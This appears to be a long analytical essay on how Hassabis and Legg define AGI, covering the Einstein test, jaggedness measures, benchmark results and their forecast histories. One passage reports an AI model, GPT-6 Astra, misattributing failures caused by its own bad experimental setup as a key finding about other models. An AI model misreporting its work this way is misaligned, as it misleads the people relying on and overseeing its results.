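Physicists could judge an AI system's answer to the Einstein test more quickly than a real discovery, because they already know that general relativity works. A new theory of gravity might go untested for decades.

Hassabis's proposed test is to give an AI only the knowledge available in 1911 and see whether it can discover general relativity. The most obvious flaw in this test is that almost no human could pass it. Every physicist in 1911 had access to much the same literature, and one of them, Einstein, found the theory. Legg set his own threshold lower to avoid requirements like this. Hassabis can reply that he is comparing the machine with what humans have achieved collectively, but then a fair test would give the machine many attempts.

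Suppose that a thousand physicists were equally well placed to find general relativity and that an AI system is exactly as good as one of them, so that each independent run has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. A single run will almost certainly fail. The chance of at least one success in a thousand runs is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{1000}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.63.$$

One failed run is therefore very weak evidence about whether the system is as capable as a physicist of 1911. A single success among a million runs might be luck, and somebody would still have to find the right theory among the million answers. An examiner who has studied general relativity would recognize it at once, but would then be making a judgment that the system ought to make for itself.

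Instructions could also give away a lot. If an examiner asks for a theory of gravity that agrees with special relativity, the system doesn't have to come up with Einstein's question itself, and the test becomes much more like solving an assigned problem. Without instructions, the system might work on something else. If it produced a good theory of superconductivity, which physicists discovered in 1911 but could not explain for decades, it would fail the test as Hassabis states it, even though it had done what he wants from an AGI.

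In these accounts Hassabis did not limit the number of runs or say whether the system must produce Einstein's equations for gravity or only his central idea. The version that 程 describes rules out any outside hints, but Hassabis did not mention hints to Manyika. The accounts also differ on what a pass would mean. The Asia Business Daily quoted him, in translation, as saying that a system that could do this would be an AGI. But he told Manyika he would want several examples of real invention before a system could "start even being a candidate", and then an exhaustive search for flaws. Under this stricter rule, a machine that derived general relativity but couldn't learn a new board game would not be an AGI.

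Asking for several discoveries makes luck an unlikely explanation. A system with a 5% chance of stumbling on each of three unrelated discoveries would make all three about once in 8,000 tries.

### Models that have read only old books

Researchers can't run the Einstein test on an existing model by disguising the physics. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an experiment on a model with 20 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The model had to pick which of two rival explanations reinterpreted the evidence, in three episodes from the history of science and two invented ones. It chose correctly 87% of the time when it saw the real names and 48% of the time when the experimenters replaced them, which is about as good as guessing. But it still got relativity right in all twelve disguised trials, because the expression $(1-v^2)^{-1/2}$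 is recognizable even when its symbols are renamed. The experiment was modest, with only twelve trials per episode and one fairly small model, but it shows that a single expression can be enough to reveal the answer.

The alternative is to train a new model on only old text, and several groups had tried this by the middle of 2026. As 张 reports, an independent researcher trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. He gave it descriptions of observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and the thought experiment about a lift that had led Einstein toward general relativity. It once answered that light breaks up into a multitude of independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it mostly failed and produced plausible imitations of old physics writing. This test was easier than the one Hassabis proposed,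 because the thought experiment was a large hint.

Talkie, a larger model with 13 billion parameters, learned from text written up to 1930. Its makers refer to Hassabis's question, according to *Talkie*, a newsletter article about the model. They also wanted to know whether it could learn to program a computer, as a bright person from 1930 surely could. Sloan (2026), in *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)*, reports that it couldn't really do this.

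Talkie also produced facts that its training data should not have contained. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) notes that it could name the American president of 1936, and 张 reports that it sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly. Old books pick up modern text when libraries scan them, and the dates in catalogs are often wrong. Another model, supposedly trained only on London texts from 1800 to 1875, sometimes produced the phrase "Digitized by Google".

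Luo and colleagues tried harder than most to prevent this. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model, TypewriterLM, on English text from 1700 to 1913, after stripping out library stamps, web addresses and editors' notes. Developers normally teach a model to follow instructions with examples that people or newer models write today, which would bring modern ideas back in. Luo and colleagues used answers made up almost entirely of words from the old source passages. To check the cutoff, they measured how surprising the model found descriptions of 2,344 historical events, in bits per byte:

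$$\text{surprise} = \frac{-\log_2 P(\text{description})}{\text{length of the description in bytes}},$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model assigns to the text. Models trained on old text were more surprised by events after their cutoff dates, while surprise in a modern model stayed fairly flat across the years. This is good evidence that the cutoff mostly works. It can't rule out a single later footnote about curved space, and for the Einstein test one footnote might be enough.

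The cleaner models, though, aren't very capable. On a set of hard multiple-choice questions from school science, TypewriterLM scored 27.9%, where guessing would score about 25%. Talkie scored 35.6%, and a modern model less than a third of Talkie's size scored 51.6%. Only 70 million of the 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in TypewriterLM's training text came from a collection of Royal Society papers. The digitized books contain more science, but all the text is in English, and Einstein published his early work in German. A model that barely beats guessing at school science was unlikely to find general relativity, so its failure is weak evidence about what a larger system could invent.

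Einstein read far less than 54 billion tokens, so the test measures how well a system learns from limited data as well as how inventive it is. Hassabis would presumably accept this, since he considers learning central to AGI. But a failed test wouldn't show which ability the system lacked.

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests artificial worlds with hidden laws as another way to test for invention. A model can't have learned the laws of an invented world from its training data, and researchers can generate as much data as they like. The computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues did something similar with simulated planets that obeyed Newton's law of gravity, as 张 recounts. Their model learned from the orbits but never found Newton's law. It produced a different incorrect law of gravity for each planetary system.

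### What AI had invented by late November 2026

Meanwhile, models trained on a vast body of text were proving theorems that people had failed to prove for decades. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had obtained from the company's models. The proof was 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean community verified it, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The work took about six weeks, and other mathematicians soon cut the proof to about 76,000 lines, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026).

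In Hassabis's terms, this is proving a given conjecture. The result is still awkward for him, because the Riemann hypothesis was his example of something he wanted an AI system to pose, and Riemann posed it in passing.

Six weeks earlier, on October 6, OpenAI had announced 722 manuscripts, each solving a well-known open problem (Häggström, *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, 2026). The company's results that day included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, under the usual assumptions, for many optimization problems no efficient program can do even slightly better than the standard approximate methods. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction (quoted in Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, October 2026).

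The Unique Games proof also counts as proving a given conjecture, since people had posed the problem, but it required a new mathematical object. Mullainathan made a similar point about a May 2026 AI result that disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He called it a real conceptual advance that introduced some new, small-scale abstractions, although it drew together ideas already in the literature. Proving and creating therefore overlap more than Hassabis's examples suggest, because proving a sufficiently hard conjecture can require inventing something.

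These proofs are evidence against the broadest claims that AI only recombines what it has read. They are weaker evidence against a narrower argument in *LLMs can't jump*, by Tom Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Hassabis's laboratory. Zahavy grants that a language model could plausibly derive the consequences of general relativity if somebody gave it Einstein's assumptions. He denies that it could reach those assumptions from a handful of observations, and suggests that a system would need a physically realistic model of the world to do so. A mathematician proving a conjecture has a precise target from the start, and the autumn's proofs did not test whether AI could manage without one. Zahavy's argument also covers only language models, and Hassabis told CMSWire's interviewer that he was open to hybrid systems that combine them with other methods.

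Mathematics also gives AI unusually good feedback. Lean can immediately check whether a step in a model's proof is valid, while an experiment in training AI costs money and produces noisy results. Researchers could run a small Einstein test under those harder conditions by asking a model to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found and the model had not seen. They would still supply the goal and the measure of success, so even a pass would be closer to solving an assigned problem than to posing a conjecture.

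The nearest thing to a new physical theory is an 83-page paper that Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a Stanford physicist who also works at OpenAI, wrote with GPT-6 Astra and posted in late November. It proposes a way to reconcile gravity with quantum mechanics in empty space, and it reproduces a famous formula for the entropy of black holes. Physicists were still disputing the proposal when VentureBeat described it. If it holds up, it might be the sort of new physics that Hassabis asks for, though a human physicist chose the problem and worked on it throughout. In another project that month, the physicist Nathaniel Craig supplied the strategy and Astra did most of the detailed proof. Neither case shows an AI system deciding for itself what was worth explaining.

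In none of these results did an AI system pose a conjecture that mathematicians consider important. Less than a week after the proof, a fellow researcher told the mathematician Olle Häggström that AI lacked genuine creativity because it had never come up with a question on a par with Riemann's. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* (2026), Häggström says he thinks that asking for such a question now is moving the goalposts.

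Hassabis had already told Manyika that posing such a conjecture was different from solving one, so it would be unfair to say he changed his standard in response to the proof. But the absence of a great AI conjecture is weak evidence so far that AI can't pose one. Models able to prove such results had existed for a few months at most, and mathematicians usually need much longer to learn whether a question was good. An AI system might therefore have already posed an important conjecture without anyone knowing it.

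## Consistency: no glaring weakness in any domain

A system could pass the Einstein test and still not be an AGI by Hassabis's definition, because he also requires consistency. The system must perform reliably across all cognitive domains, without failing at tasks that people find easy. The opposite is jaggedness, expert-level performance on some tasks alongside failure on simple ones. Toner observes in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* that AI models keep improving but also keep failing, often in confusing places.

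Consistency is separate from peak ability, so a system that performed like a mediocre student in every subject would still be consistent.

### "PhD intelligences" and the months-long search

In September 2025 Hassabis said it was nonsense for competitors to call their models "PhD intelligences", as Windows Central's *Google DeepMind CEO dismisses claims of PhD-level AI as "nonsense"* reported. He accepted that the models had some PhD-level abilities, but said a general intelligence should perform "across the board at the PhD level". He also complained that chatbots give wrong answers when people ask a question in a certain way, and that they can't keep learning.

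Hassabis's phrase sets a level of performance and requires it in every subject. That is more consistency than any person has, since a chemist with a doctorate, for example, usually knows little about medieval law. Hassabis can ask this of a machine because he compares the machine with the combined achievements of humanity.

He has also said, as a rule of thumb, that finding a flaw in an AGI should take a team of experts months rather than minutes. To see how large an improvement that is, suppose one person asks a chatbot a question every minute and typically finds a flaw after ten minutes. The chatbot then fails about one question in ten. If ten experts each ask a better system 100 questions a day and typically need 60 working days to find a flaw, they have asked 60,000 questions. That system fails about one question in 60,000, which is 6,000 times less often.

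Hassabis's rule of thumb still allows some flaws. At one failure in 60,000, a product that answers ten million questions a day would fail on about 170 of them. The rule resembles Legg's search for failures, but Legg counts only failures at things people typically do, whereas Hassabis's rule includes no definition of a flaw.

### Breadth, reliability and robustness

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy likes to cite a model that can reorganize a program of 100,000 lines but tells someone who wants to wash their car to walk the fifty meters to the car wash (recounted in dsebastien's *Jagged Intelligence*). Newer models may well get this right, but the example is still useful because one bad answer like this could have several causes.

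The model might lack the everyday reasoning that the question requires, which would be a failure of breadth (having every cognitive ability that people have). Or it might usually answer correctly but have made a mistake this time, which would be a failure of reliability (doing the same task right every time). The wording might also have misled it, since most advice about a fifty-meter trip is to walk. A robust system would answer correctly however the question is worded.

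Testers can tell these causes apart by asking the same question fifty times to measure reliability, rewording it to measure robustness, and asking different questions that need the same reasoning to see whether the ability is missing.

Two systems can have the same average score but fail in different ways. Suppose system A always answers a question correctly in nine wordings and never in the tenth, while system B is right 90% of the time in every wording. Both average 90% across the ten wordings. If B's errors are independent, its users can ask three times and take the majority answer, which will be right about 97% of the time. Asking A three times in the tenth wording produces the same wrong answer each time.

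Researchers in a fellowship program at Anthropic measured a similar difference in 2025. They divided reasoning models' errors into systematic ones, which recur, and incoherent ones, which vary from one attempt to the next. As tasks got harder and the models' reasoning got longer, incoherent errors made up a growing share of the total. This suggests that some failures on hard tasks are closer to B's than to A's, and that repeated attempts could reduce them. But combining attempts is much harder for research reports than for multiple-choice questions, where a majority vote is easy to take.

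### How small error rates add up

Reliability matters most on long tasks. If a system succeeds at each step with probability $p$, a task has $n$ steps, and any error ruins the result, then the chance of finishing correctly is

$$P(\text{success}) = p^n, \qquad 0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

A system that gets each step right 99% of the time would therefore fail most 100-step tasks. Its chance of having made no mistakes drops below half at the 69th step.

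| Success at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | practically 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A system that gets 99% of steps right and one that gets 99.9% right would look almost equally good on a test of single steps, but the second would complete a 100-step task about two and a half times as often.

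The formula assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. Both assumptions are too pessimistic for many real tasks. People finish long projects despite making many mistakes, because they notice most of them. Noticing errors can therefore matter as much as avoiding them. If a system with 99% success at each step caught and fixed nine errors out of ten, its effective error rate would fall to 0.1% per step, and its chance of completing 100 steps would rise from 37% to 90%.

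*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked GPT-6 Astra to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. Astra set the limit on the length of those models' output too low, a small mistake that was easy to fix, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, when its own setup had caused them.

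Some work tolerates many more errors. Coey points out in *On Jaggedness* that best-case performance matters most where one success is enough, as with a mathematical proof, while worst-case performance matters most where a single mistake could cause irreversible harm. A program that checks proofs can discard a thousand bad attempts and keep the good one. A model could therefore be superb at mathematics but unsafe to leave in charge of a company's accounts, even with the same error rate in both.

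### What the ten faculties cover

Burnell and colleagues have published the most detailed plan for checking that an AI system has no missing abilities. Their protocol ranks the system against a sample of adults on ten faculties. They break each faculty into narrower abilities and describe how good the existing tests are.

| Faculty | Some of the abilities it includes | Existing tests (March 2026) |
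|---|---|---|
| Perception | Counting objects, understanding a scene, following speech | Useful tests exist |
| Generation | Speaking clearly, writing correct code, operating a computer | – |
| Attention | Ignoring distractions, noticing unexpected changes | Large gaps |
| Learning | Picking up a skill through practice or by watching someone | Large gaps |
| Memory | Knowing facts, recalling events, remembering to do something later | Useful tests exist for world knowledge |
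| Reasoning | Deduction, analogy, finding the best explanation | – |
| Metacognition | Knowing one's limits, judging one's confidence, noticing errors | Large gaps |
| Executive functions | Planning, resisting a habitual response, switching between tasks | – |
| Problem solving | Everyday physics, mathematics, forming scientific hypotheses | Useful tests exist |
| Social cognition | Working out what others believe, cooperating, negotiating | Large gaps |

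A dash means that Burnell and colleagues don't single out the faculty either way. Metacognition, which includes noticing errors, lacks good tests, and a system that can't notice its errors will struggle with long tasks. The ability to keep learning, which Hassabis says current systems lack, belongs to another faculty without good tests. A profile based on the tests available in March 2026 would therefore be least reliable for the faculties where there is most reason to doubt the systems.

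The protocol has several safeguards against misleading scores. Each task should isolate one ability, so that testers can locate a weakness. The set should include tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI, as well as tasks at the limits of human ability. It should also mix formats, such as multiple-choice and open questions, because an odd format can raise or lower scores for both people and machines. Testers also have to decide which tools to allow in each test. If the system can search the internet during a history quiz, the quiz no longer measures its memory.

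Testers would then combine the results into one score for each faculty. They could add up the task scores or use item-response theory, a statistical method that estimates ability while accounting for the difficulty of each question. Either way, Burnell and colleagues want them to report how uncertain each score is, because a badly worded prompt can distort a result and a test can measure something other than the faculty it is meant for.

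Combining scores can hide the weaknesses that a consistency requirement is meant to rule out. The paper lists six kinds of learning. Suppose a typical adult scores 60 out of 100 on each, while an AI system scores 90 on five of them and zero on learning through practice. The system's average is 75, so it beats the typical adult at "learning" even though it can't get better at anything by practicing it. Testers could avoid this by setting a minimum score for each narrower ability as well as for each faculty, but they would need many more tests.

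The profile also measures breadth better than reliability. Burnell and colleagues treat variation between repeated runs as measurement uncertainty, which is reasonable if the aim is to estimate average ability. But the variation is one of the results for someone who wants to know whether the system is consistent. Testers could report how many tasks the system gets right on all ten of ten attempts, and its worst result across several wordings of a question.

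A profile with no weak faculty wouldn't guarantee that a system can do a job. Burnell and colleagues say that researchers still need to show how each faculty relates to real-world performance, and that anyone who deploys a system should test it on the work it will do. Speed also matters, because an assistant that takes six hours to book a flight is much less useful than one that takes a minute.

### A number for jaggedness

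A profile shows where a system is weak, but it doesn't summarize how uneven the system is overall. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose an index that does. They first convert the system's result on each task into a z-score, which is its distance from the human average in units of the human standard deviation:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

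Here $x_i$ is the system's score on task $i$, $\mu_i$ is the human average and $\sigma_i$ is the human standard deviation. Each z-score is capped at, for example, 3 in either direction, so that one vastly superhuman result doesn't outweigh the rest. The jaggedness index $J$ is the standard deviation of the system's z-scores. A system with the same z-score on every task has an index of zero, whether that score is above or below the human average.

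Their worked example uses a 15-question mathematics contest for strong high school students and a set of visual puzzles.

| Model | Mathematics: score and z | Visual puzzles: score and z | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 6.24 out of 15 | 64.2% | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 (+1.99) | 41% (−1.02) | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 (+2.29) | 75% (+0.47) | 0.91 |

The newer model improved on both tasks, but more on the one where the older model was weak, so its index fell. Two tasks are far too few to measure a model's overall jaggedness, and Morris and colleagues present the numbers only to illustrate the method.

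The choice of human baseline also affects the result. The human mathematics scores come from people good enough to enter the contest. Most adults would probably get almost none of the questions right, so both models would likely reach the cap of 3 against ordinary adults. Gemini 2.5 Pro's index would then be about 2.0, and Gemini 3 Pro's about 1.3. A list of practical skills, or of the jobs people give to AI, would also produce different profiles.

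### How uneven the models of late 2026 are

The best-known test of tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI is no longer much of an obstacle. With favorable software, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3. In OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, said that Astra used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, which in effect put it on a par with people. According to MindStudio, the ARC Prize team also cautioned that a near-perfect score doesn't prove general intelligence.

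Astra did at least as well on hard tasks. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, reported that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. So by September 2026, the gap had almost disappeared on one measure of easy tasks and one measure of hard ones.

Inconsistency remains in longer and less clearly defined work. Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centers, and research design. Each model had about the same background information as a new employee, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt at each task without human help (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The researchers graded the work against the standards they apply to their colleagues.

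In the October results, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% of the required items. Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected each of those pieces of work or sent it back for revision. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a cluttered chart, whereas a human designer made a simple one.

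A second round in November tested newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached contractor level at analyzing a data center. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempts and miss the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is another failure of metacognition.

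A model can average 82% and still finish no tasks, for the same reason that a 99% success rate per step can be too low. If a task had ten required items and a model had an independent 82% chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten only about 14% of the time. At 65%, it would do so about 1% of the time.

These results are good evidence that current models fall short of skilled professionals in several kinds of work. They are weaker evidence that the models fall short of Legg's minimal AGI, since most adults couldn't do Epoch's work either. The test also gets harder as models improve. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, so AI fails a larger share of the remaining tasks than of Epoch's work as a whole.

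Learning from experience is closer to what Legg means, because nearly everyone can do it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) described a test in which models repeatedly played a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers. The researchers saw little evidence that the models learned from their earlier attempts. The result may not hold for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, which came out later.

Newer models play another game well, up to a point. In Slay the Spire, a strategy game, players build a deck of cards over a long series of fights. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at the base difficulty but only 17% at the hardest, where top human players win an estimated 85%. The hardest setting presumably leaves less room for mistakes, so an error rate that hardly matters in the easy game could lose many runs in the hard one. On the 2026 sequel, which models know less about,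 Astra won 35% at the hardest setting, while the best people win about 95%. The comparison with top players matters for Hassabis's threshold but not for Legg's, since typical players win far less than 85% of runs at the hardest setting.

Models are also uneven across technical subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra a record 170 on Epoch's mathematics index and 164 on its software index, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. In November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, but found it bad at software engineering. These rankings compare models with one another, and a model that trails its competitors at programming can still program better than nearly all people, so this is not the sort of weakness that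 would surprise us in a person.

Whether such systems already count as AGI depends heavily on whether the definition includes consistency. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the business professor Ethan Mollick called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". Under Hassabis's definition, which requires consistency, a jagged system cannot be AGI.

### Whether the gaps close as models improve

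Average performance can rise for a long time without removing jaggedness. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) shows how with a simplified mathematical model. In the model, the truth is like the height of rough ground along a road. An AI system knows the height only at randomly scattered points and estimates everything in between. Its estimates are good near the known points and worst in the middle of long gaps.

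Training on more data adds points, so the average gap shrinks. But the spacing remains random, and some gaps are always much longer than others. Users run into the long gaps more often than they might expect, because a randomly chosen place is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one. If the known points average one per kilometer, the gap around a randomly chosen place averages two kilometers. With ten times as many points, errors are smaller everywhere and the average gap is 100 meters, but the gap a user lands in still averages twice as much, at 200 meters.

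The model assumes the known points are random, but developers can do better than random by collecting data where their systems fail. The fall in Gemini's index fits this more hopeful view, though on only two tasks. Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, but they acknowledge that a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself whatever it lacked.

Even if the gaps do close, the weakest ability may reach the human level long after the others have passed it. Coey warns that worst-case tests are misleading when jaggedness is high. Someone who waits for consistency before announcing AGI may announce it years after the system became superhuman at most things. Morris and colleagues similarly argue that a jagged system could transform society well before it was highly capable in every domain.

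### People are uneven too

The main objection to requiring consistency is that no person has it. People fall for visual illusions, forget a list of twenty words and make mistakes in long multiplication. A team of experts could find a flaw in anyone within minutes, so everyone would fail Hassabis's rule if it counted every flaw.

Morris and colleagues argue that typical human unevenness should be the standard. They define a model as smooth if it has the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses as people, and as jagged only where it departs from that pattern. Multiplying two twelve-digit numbers in one's head would then not test consistency, because hardly anyone can do it, but failing to count the chairs in a photograph would weigh heavily against a model.

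This is a good answer, but their index doesn't fully put it into practice, because it compares a model with the average of many people. Averages are smoother than individuals. Suppose that scores on two tests have a correlation of 0.4 and follow a normal distribution. The difference between one person's two z-scores then has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{2(1-0.4)} \approx 1.1.$$

Gemini 2.5 Pro's two z-scores differed by 3.0, and only about one person in 165 would have a gap at least that large. Gemini 3 Pro's differed by 1.8, and about one person in ten would have a gap at least that large. On those two tests, and with that assumed correlation, the newer model was no more uneven than many people are. A fair test would compare a model's index with the spread of indexes among individuals, rather than with zero.

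Human weaknesses are also easier to predict and fix. Somebody who can prove a difficult theorem can almost certainly count chairs, and a chemist who knows no law could study it. An employer can therefore guess much of what a person can do from a few examples, which is much riskier with a jagged AI system. This is a practical reason to care about consistency even though people lack it.

An AI system may well be more reliable than people. If a clerk miscopies one figure in 200 and an AI system miscopies one in 1,000, the system is better at the job, even though a patient examiner will eventually catch it in a mistake. Testers would need to know how often people err on the same repeated tasks before they could call such a mistake a flaw.

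Human unevenness is therefore a strong objection to the months-of-experts rule as a test of whether a machine matches a person. It is a weaker objection to Hassabis's own threshold, which requires a machine to match the whole of humanity. Someone else has each skill that a given person lacks, so gaps in individual people's abilities don't justify gaps in the machine's.

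## How far the founders' dates and definitions have moved since 2010

By late November 2026 neither founder thought AGI had arrived, so nobody could yet say whether their dates were right. Converting each forecast into calendar years still shows how steady the dates were. For example, "five to ten years" in June 2025 means mid-2030 to mid-2035.

| Date | Speaker | Forecast | Threshold | Calendar years |
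|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2009 | Legg | AGI in 2025 | "Roughly human level" | 2025 |
| December 2009 | Legg | Most likely year 2025, mean 2028, 90% between 2018 and 2036 | "Roughly human level" | 2018–2036 |
| 2011 | Legg | 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 | Human-level machine intelligence | 2018–2050 |
| 2023 | Legg | 50% by 2028 | What people can typically do | 2028 |
| December 2025 | Legg | 50% by 2028, then three to six more years to full AGI | Minimal AGI, full AGI | 2028, 2031–2034 |
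| September 2026 | Legg | Still 50% by 2028 | Minimal AGI | 2028 |
| November 25, 2026 | Legg | Over 50%, then 65%, before 2028 | Presumably minimal AGI | End of 2027 |
| 2010 (recalled in 2025) | Hassabis | A 20-year mission | "Solve intelligence" | 2030 |
| May 2023 | Hassabis | "Just a few years, maybe within a decade away" | Understanding the world at least as well as a human (the reporter's wording) | By 2033 |
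| January 2025 | Hassabis | Three to five years | All human cognitive capabilities | 2028–2030 |
| March and June 2025 | Hassabis | Five to ten years (in June, "maybe 50% chance") | The same | 2030–2035 |
| April 2026 | Hassabis | A very good chance within five years | The same | By 2031 |
| June 2026 | Hassabis | Three to five years, give or take a year at most | The same | 2029–2031 |
| October 2026 | Hassabis | Two to three years | The same | 2028–2029 |

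### Legg's 2028

Legg has expected AGI in the 2020s since 1999. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), a year-end blog post, he wrote that for ten years his prediction had been roughly human-level AGI in 2025. He then worked out a full probability distribution. Its mode, the single most likely year, was still about 2025. Its mean was later, 2028, because he gave some probability to the 2030s. He put 90% of the probability between 2018 and 2036, and said he had not become more pessimistic.

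The figure of 2028 therefore began as a mean. Al Fin (2009), in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, reported that Legg expected human-level AI "around the year 2025 to 2028", which treats the mode (2025) and the mean (2028) of one distribution as the two ends of a range. Neither is the median, the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving.

That year can be worked out from a later post. At the end of 2011 Legg left his prediction unchanged and described it as log-normal, which is a distribution with a long tail of late dates. In a log-normal distribution the median depends only on the mode and the mean. Counting from the end of 2011, the mode was 13 years away and the mean 16, so

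$$\text{median} = (\text{mode} \times \text{mean}^2)^{1/3} = (13 \times 16^2)^{1/3} \approx 14.9 \text{ years},$$

or about 2027.

Legg gave a second forecast in 2011, in an interview on the discussion site LessWrong that TIME later cited in a profile of him. Assuming no global catastrophe halted progress, he gave human-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. The 50% date is within a year of the one implied by his blog forecast from the same year, but the 90% date is about fourteen years later than the blog's, which falls in about 2036.

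The wider range was easier to defend. When Legg published the narrow one in 2009, a reader, Carl Shulman, objected that most people with comparable knowledge would disagree with it and that Legg needed to explain why they were wrong. Legg answered that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and AI gave roughly similar estimates, but conceded that they were quite likely a biased selection.

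In 2023 Legg told Patel that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. He gave Fry the same forecast in December 2025, but by then he called the target minimal AGI. He told Fry that it could arrive in roughly two years and that full AGI would follow three to six years later, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He was still giving the same figure in September 2026, 凤凰网 reported.

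### What it took to keep saying 50%

Legg's number stayed the same for about fifteen years while the time left before 2028 shrank, so his beliefs must have changed. His own figures from the LessWrong interview show by how much. Suppose he spread the 40 percentage points between 2018 and 2028 evenly, at four points a year. He would then have expected a 38% chance of AGI by the end of 2025. Since it hadn't arrived by then, the chance of its arriving by the end of 2028 should have been

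$$\frac{0.50 - 0.38}{1 - 0.38} \approx 19\%.$$

The log-normal distribution from Legg's blog gives a higher probability, about 35%. By either estimate, his 50% forecast in December 2025 meant that he had become considerably more optimistic about the following three years than he had been in 2011. This may well have been reasonable, since he had seen large language models in the meantime. But his forecast stayed steady only because good news about AI roughly made up for the time that had passed.

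The distribution on Legg's blog gave AGI about a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2025, so its absence that year counts only slightly against that forecast. It counts more against the single date of 2025 that he gave from 1999 to 2009. Legg also predicted that when AGI arrived, skeptics would deny it. In September 2026, after OpenAI's Greg Brockman announced the AGI era, Legg was among those who denied that AGI had arrived.

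At the end of 2011 Legg expected an intermediate step, an impressive "proto-AGI", within eight years. It would have basic vision, sound processing, movement control and language, nearly all of it learned rather than programmed, and it would solve a range of simple problems, including new ones. By the end of 2019 researchers had rudimentary learned versions of these abilities, but in separate systems. The closest match came in 2022, when DeepMind presented Gato, a single network that could play video games, caption images, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm, though it did not process sound. Legg's proto-AGI was therefore more than two years late, but he did not change his date for AGI itself.

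### "By 2028" and "before 2028"

On November 25, 2026, Legg finally changed the number. He put the chance of AGI before 2028 at over 50%, and then at 65%.

He also changed the preposition, which could matter more than the extra 15 points. "Before 2028" means by December 31, 2027. "By 2028" can mean the same thing, but many people use it to mean by the end of 2028. That twelve-month difference is a large share of the time left in the forecast.

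If Legg meant the end of 2027 both times, he raised his probability for that deadline from 50% to 65% in ten weeks. If he meant the end of 2028 in September, the change is much bigger. Suppose, as a simplification, that on each day before AGI arrives, it has the same chance of arriving. A 50% chance between mid-September 2026 and the end of 2028 then implies about a 32% chance before 2028, so his November figure was about double what he had implied in September.

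Under the same assumption, a 65% chance between November 25, 2026, and the end of 2027 reaches 50% in August 2027. Legg's 50% date would then have moved about four months closer if "by 2028" meant by the start of that year, or about sixteen months if it meant by the end. He told Fry that minimal AGI could be roughly two years away, which points to late 2027 and slightly favors the smaller change.

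Even the smaller change is large for him. His 2011 blog post implied a 50% date of about 2027, and by September 2026 he had moved no more than a year or two from it.

### Hassabis's windows

The earliest date linked to Hassabis is much less certain than Legg's. Hassabis recalled at Stanford in June 2026 that DeepMind's founders told investors in 2010 they would solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else (McDowell, 2026). That slogan contains no date. The journalist Steven Levy supplied one in a WIRED interview, *Demis Hassabis On The Future of Work in the Age of AI* (2025), when he said he thought it had been "like a 20-year mission" and asked whether DeepMind was on track after fifteen years. Hassabis said it was "pretty much dead on track".

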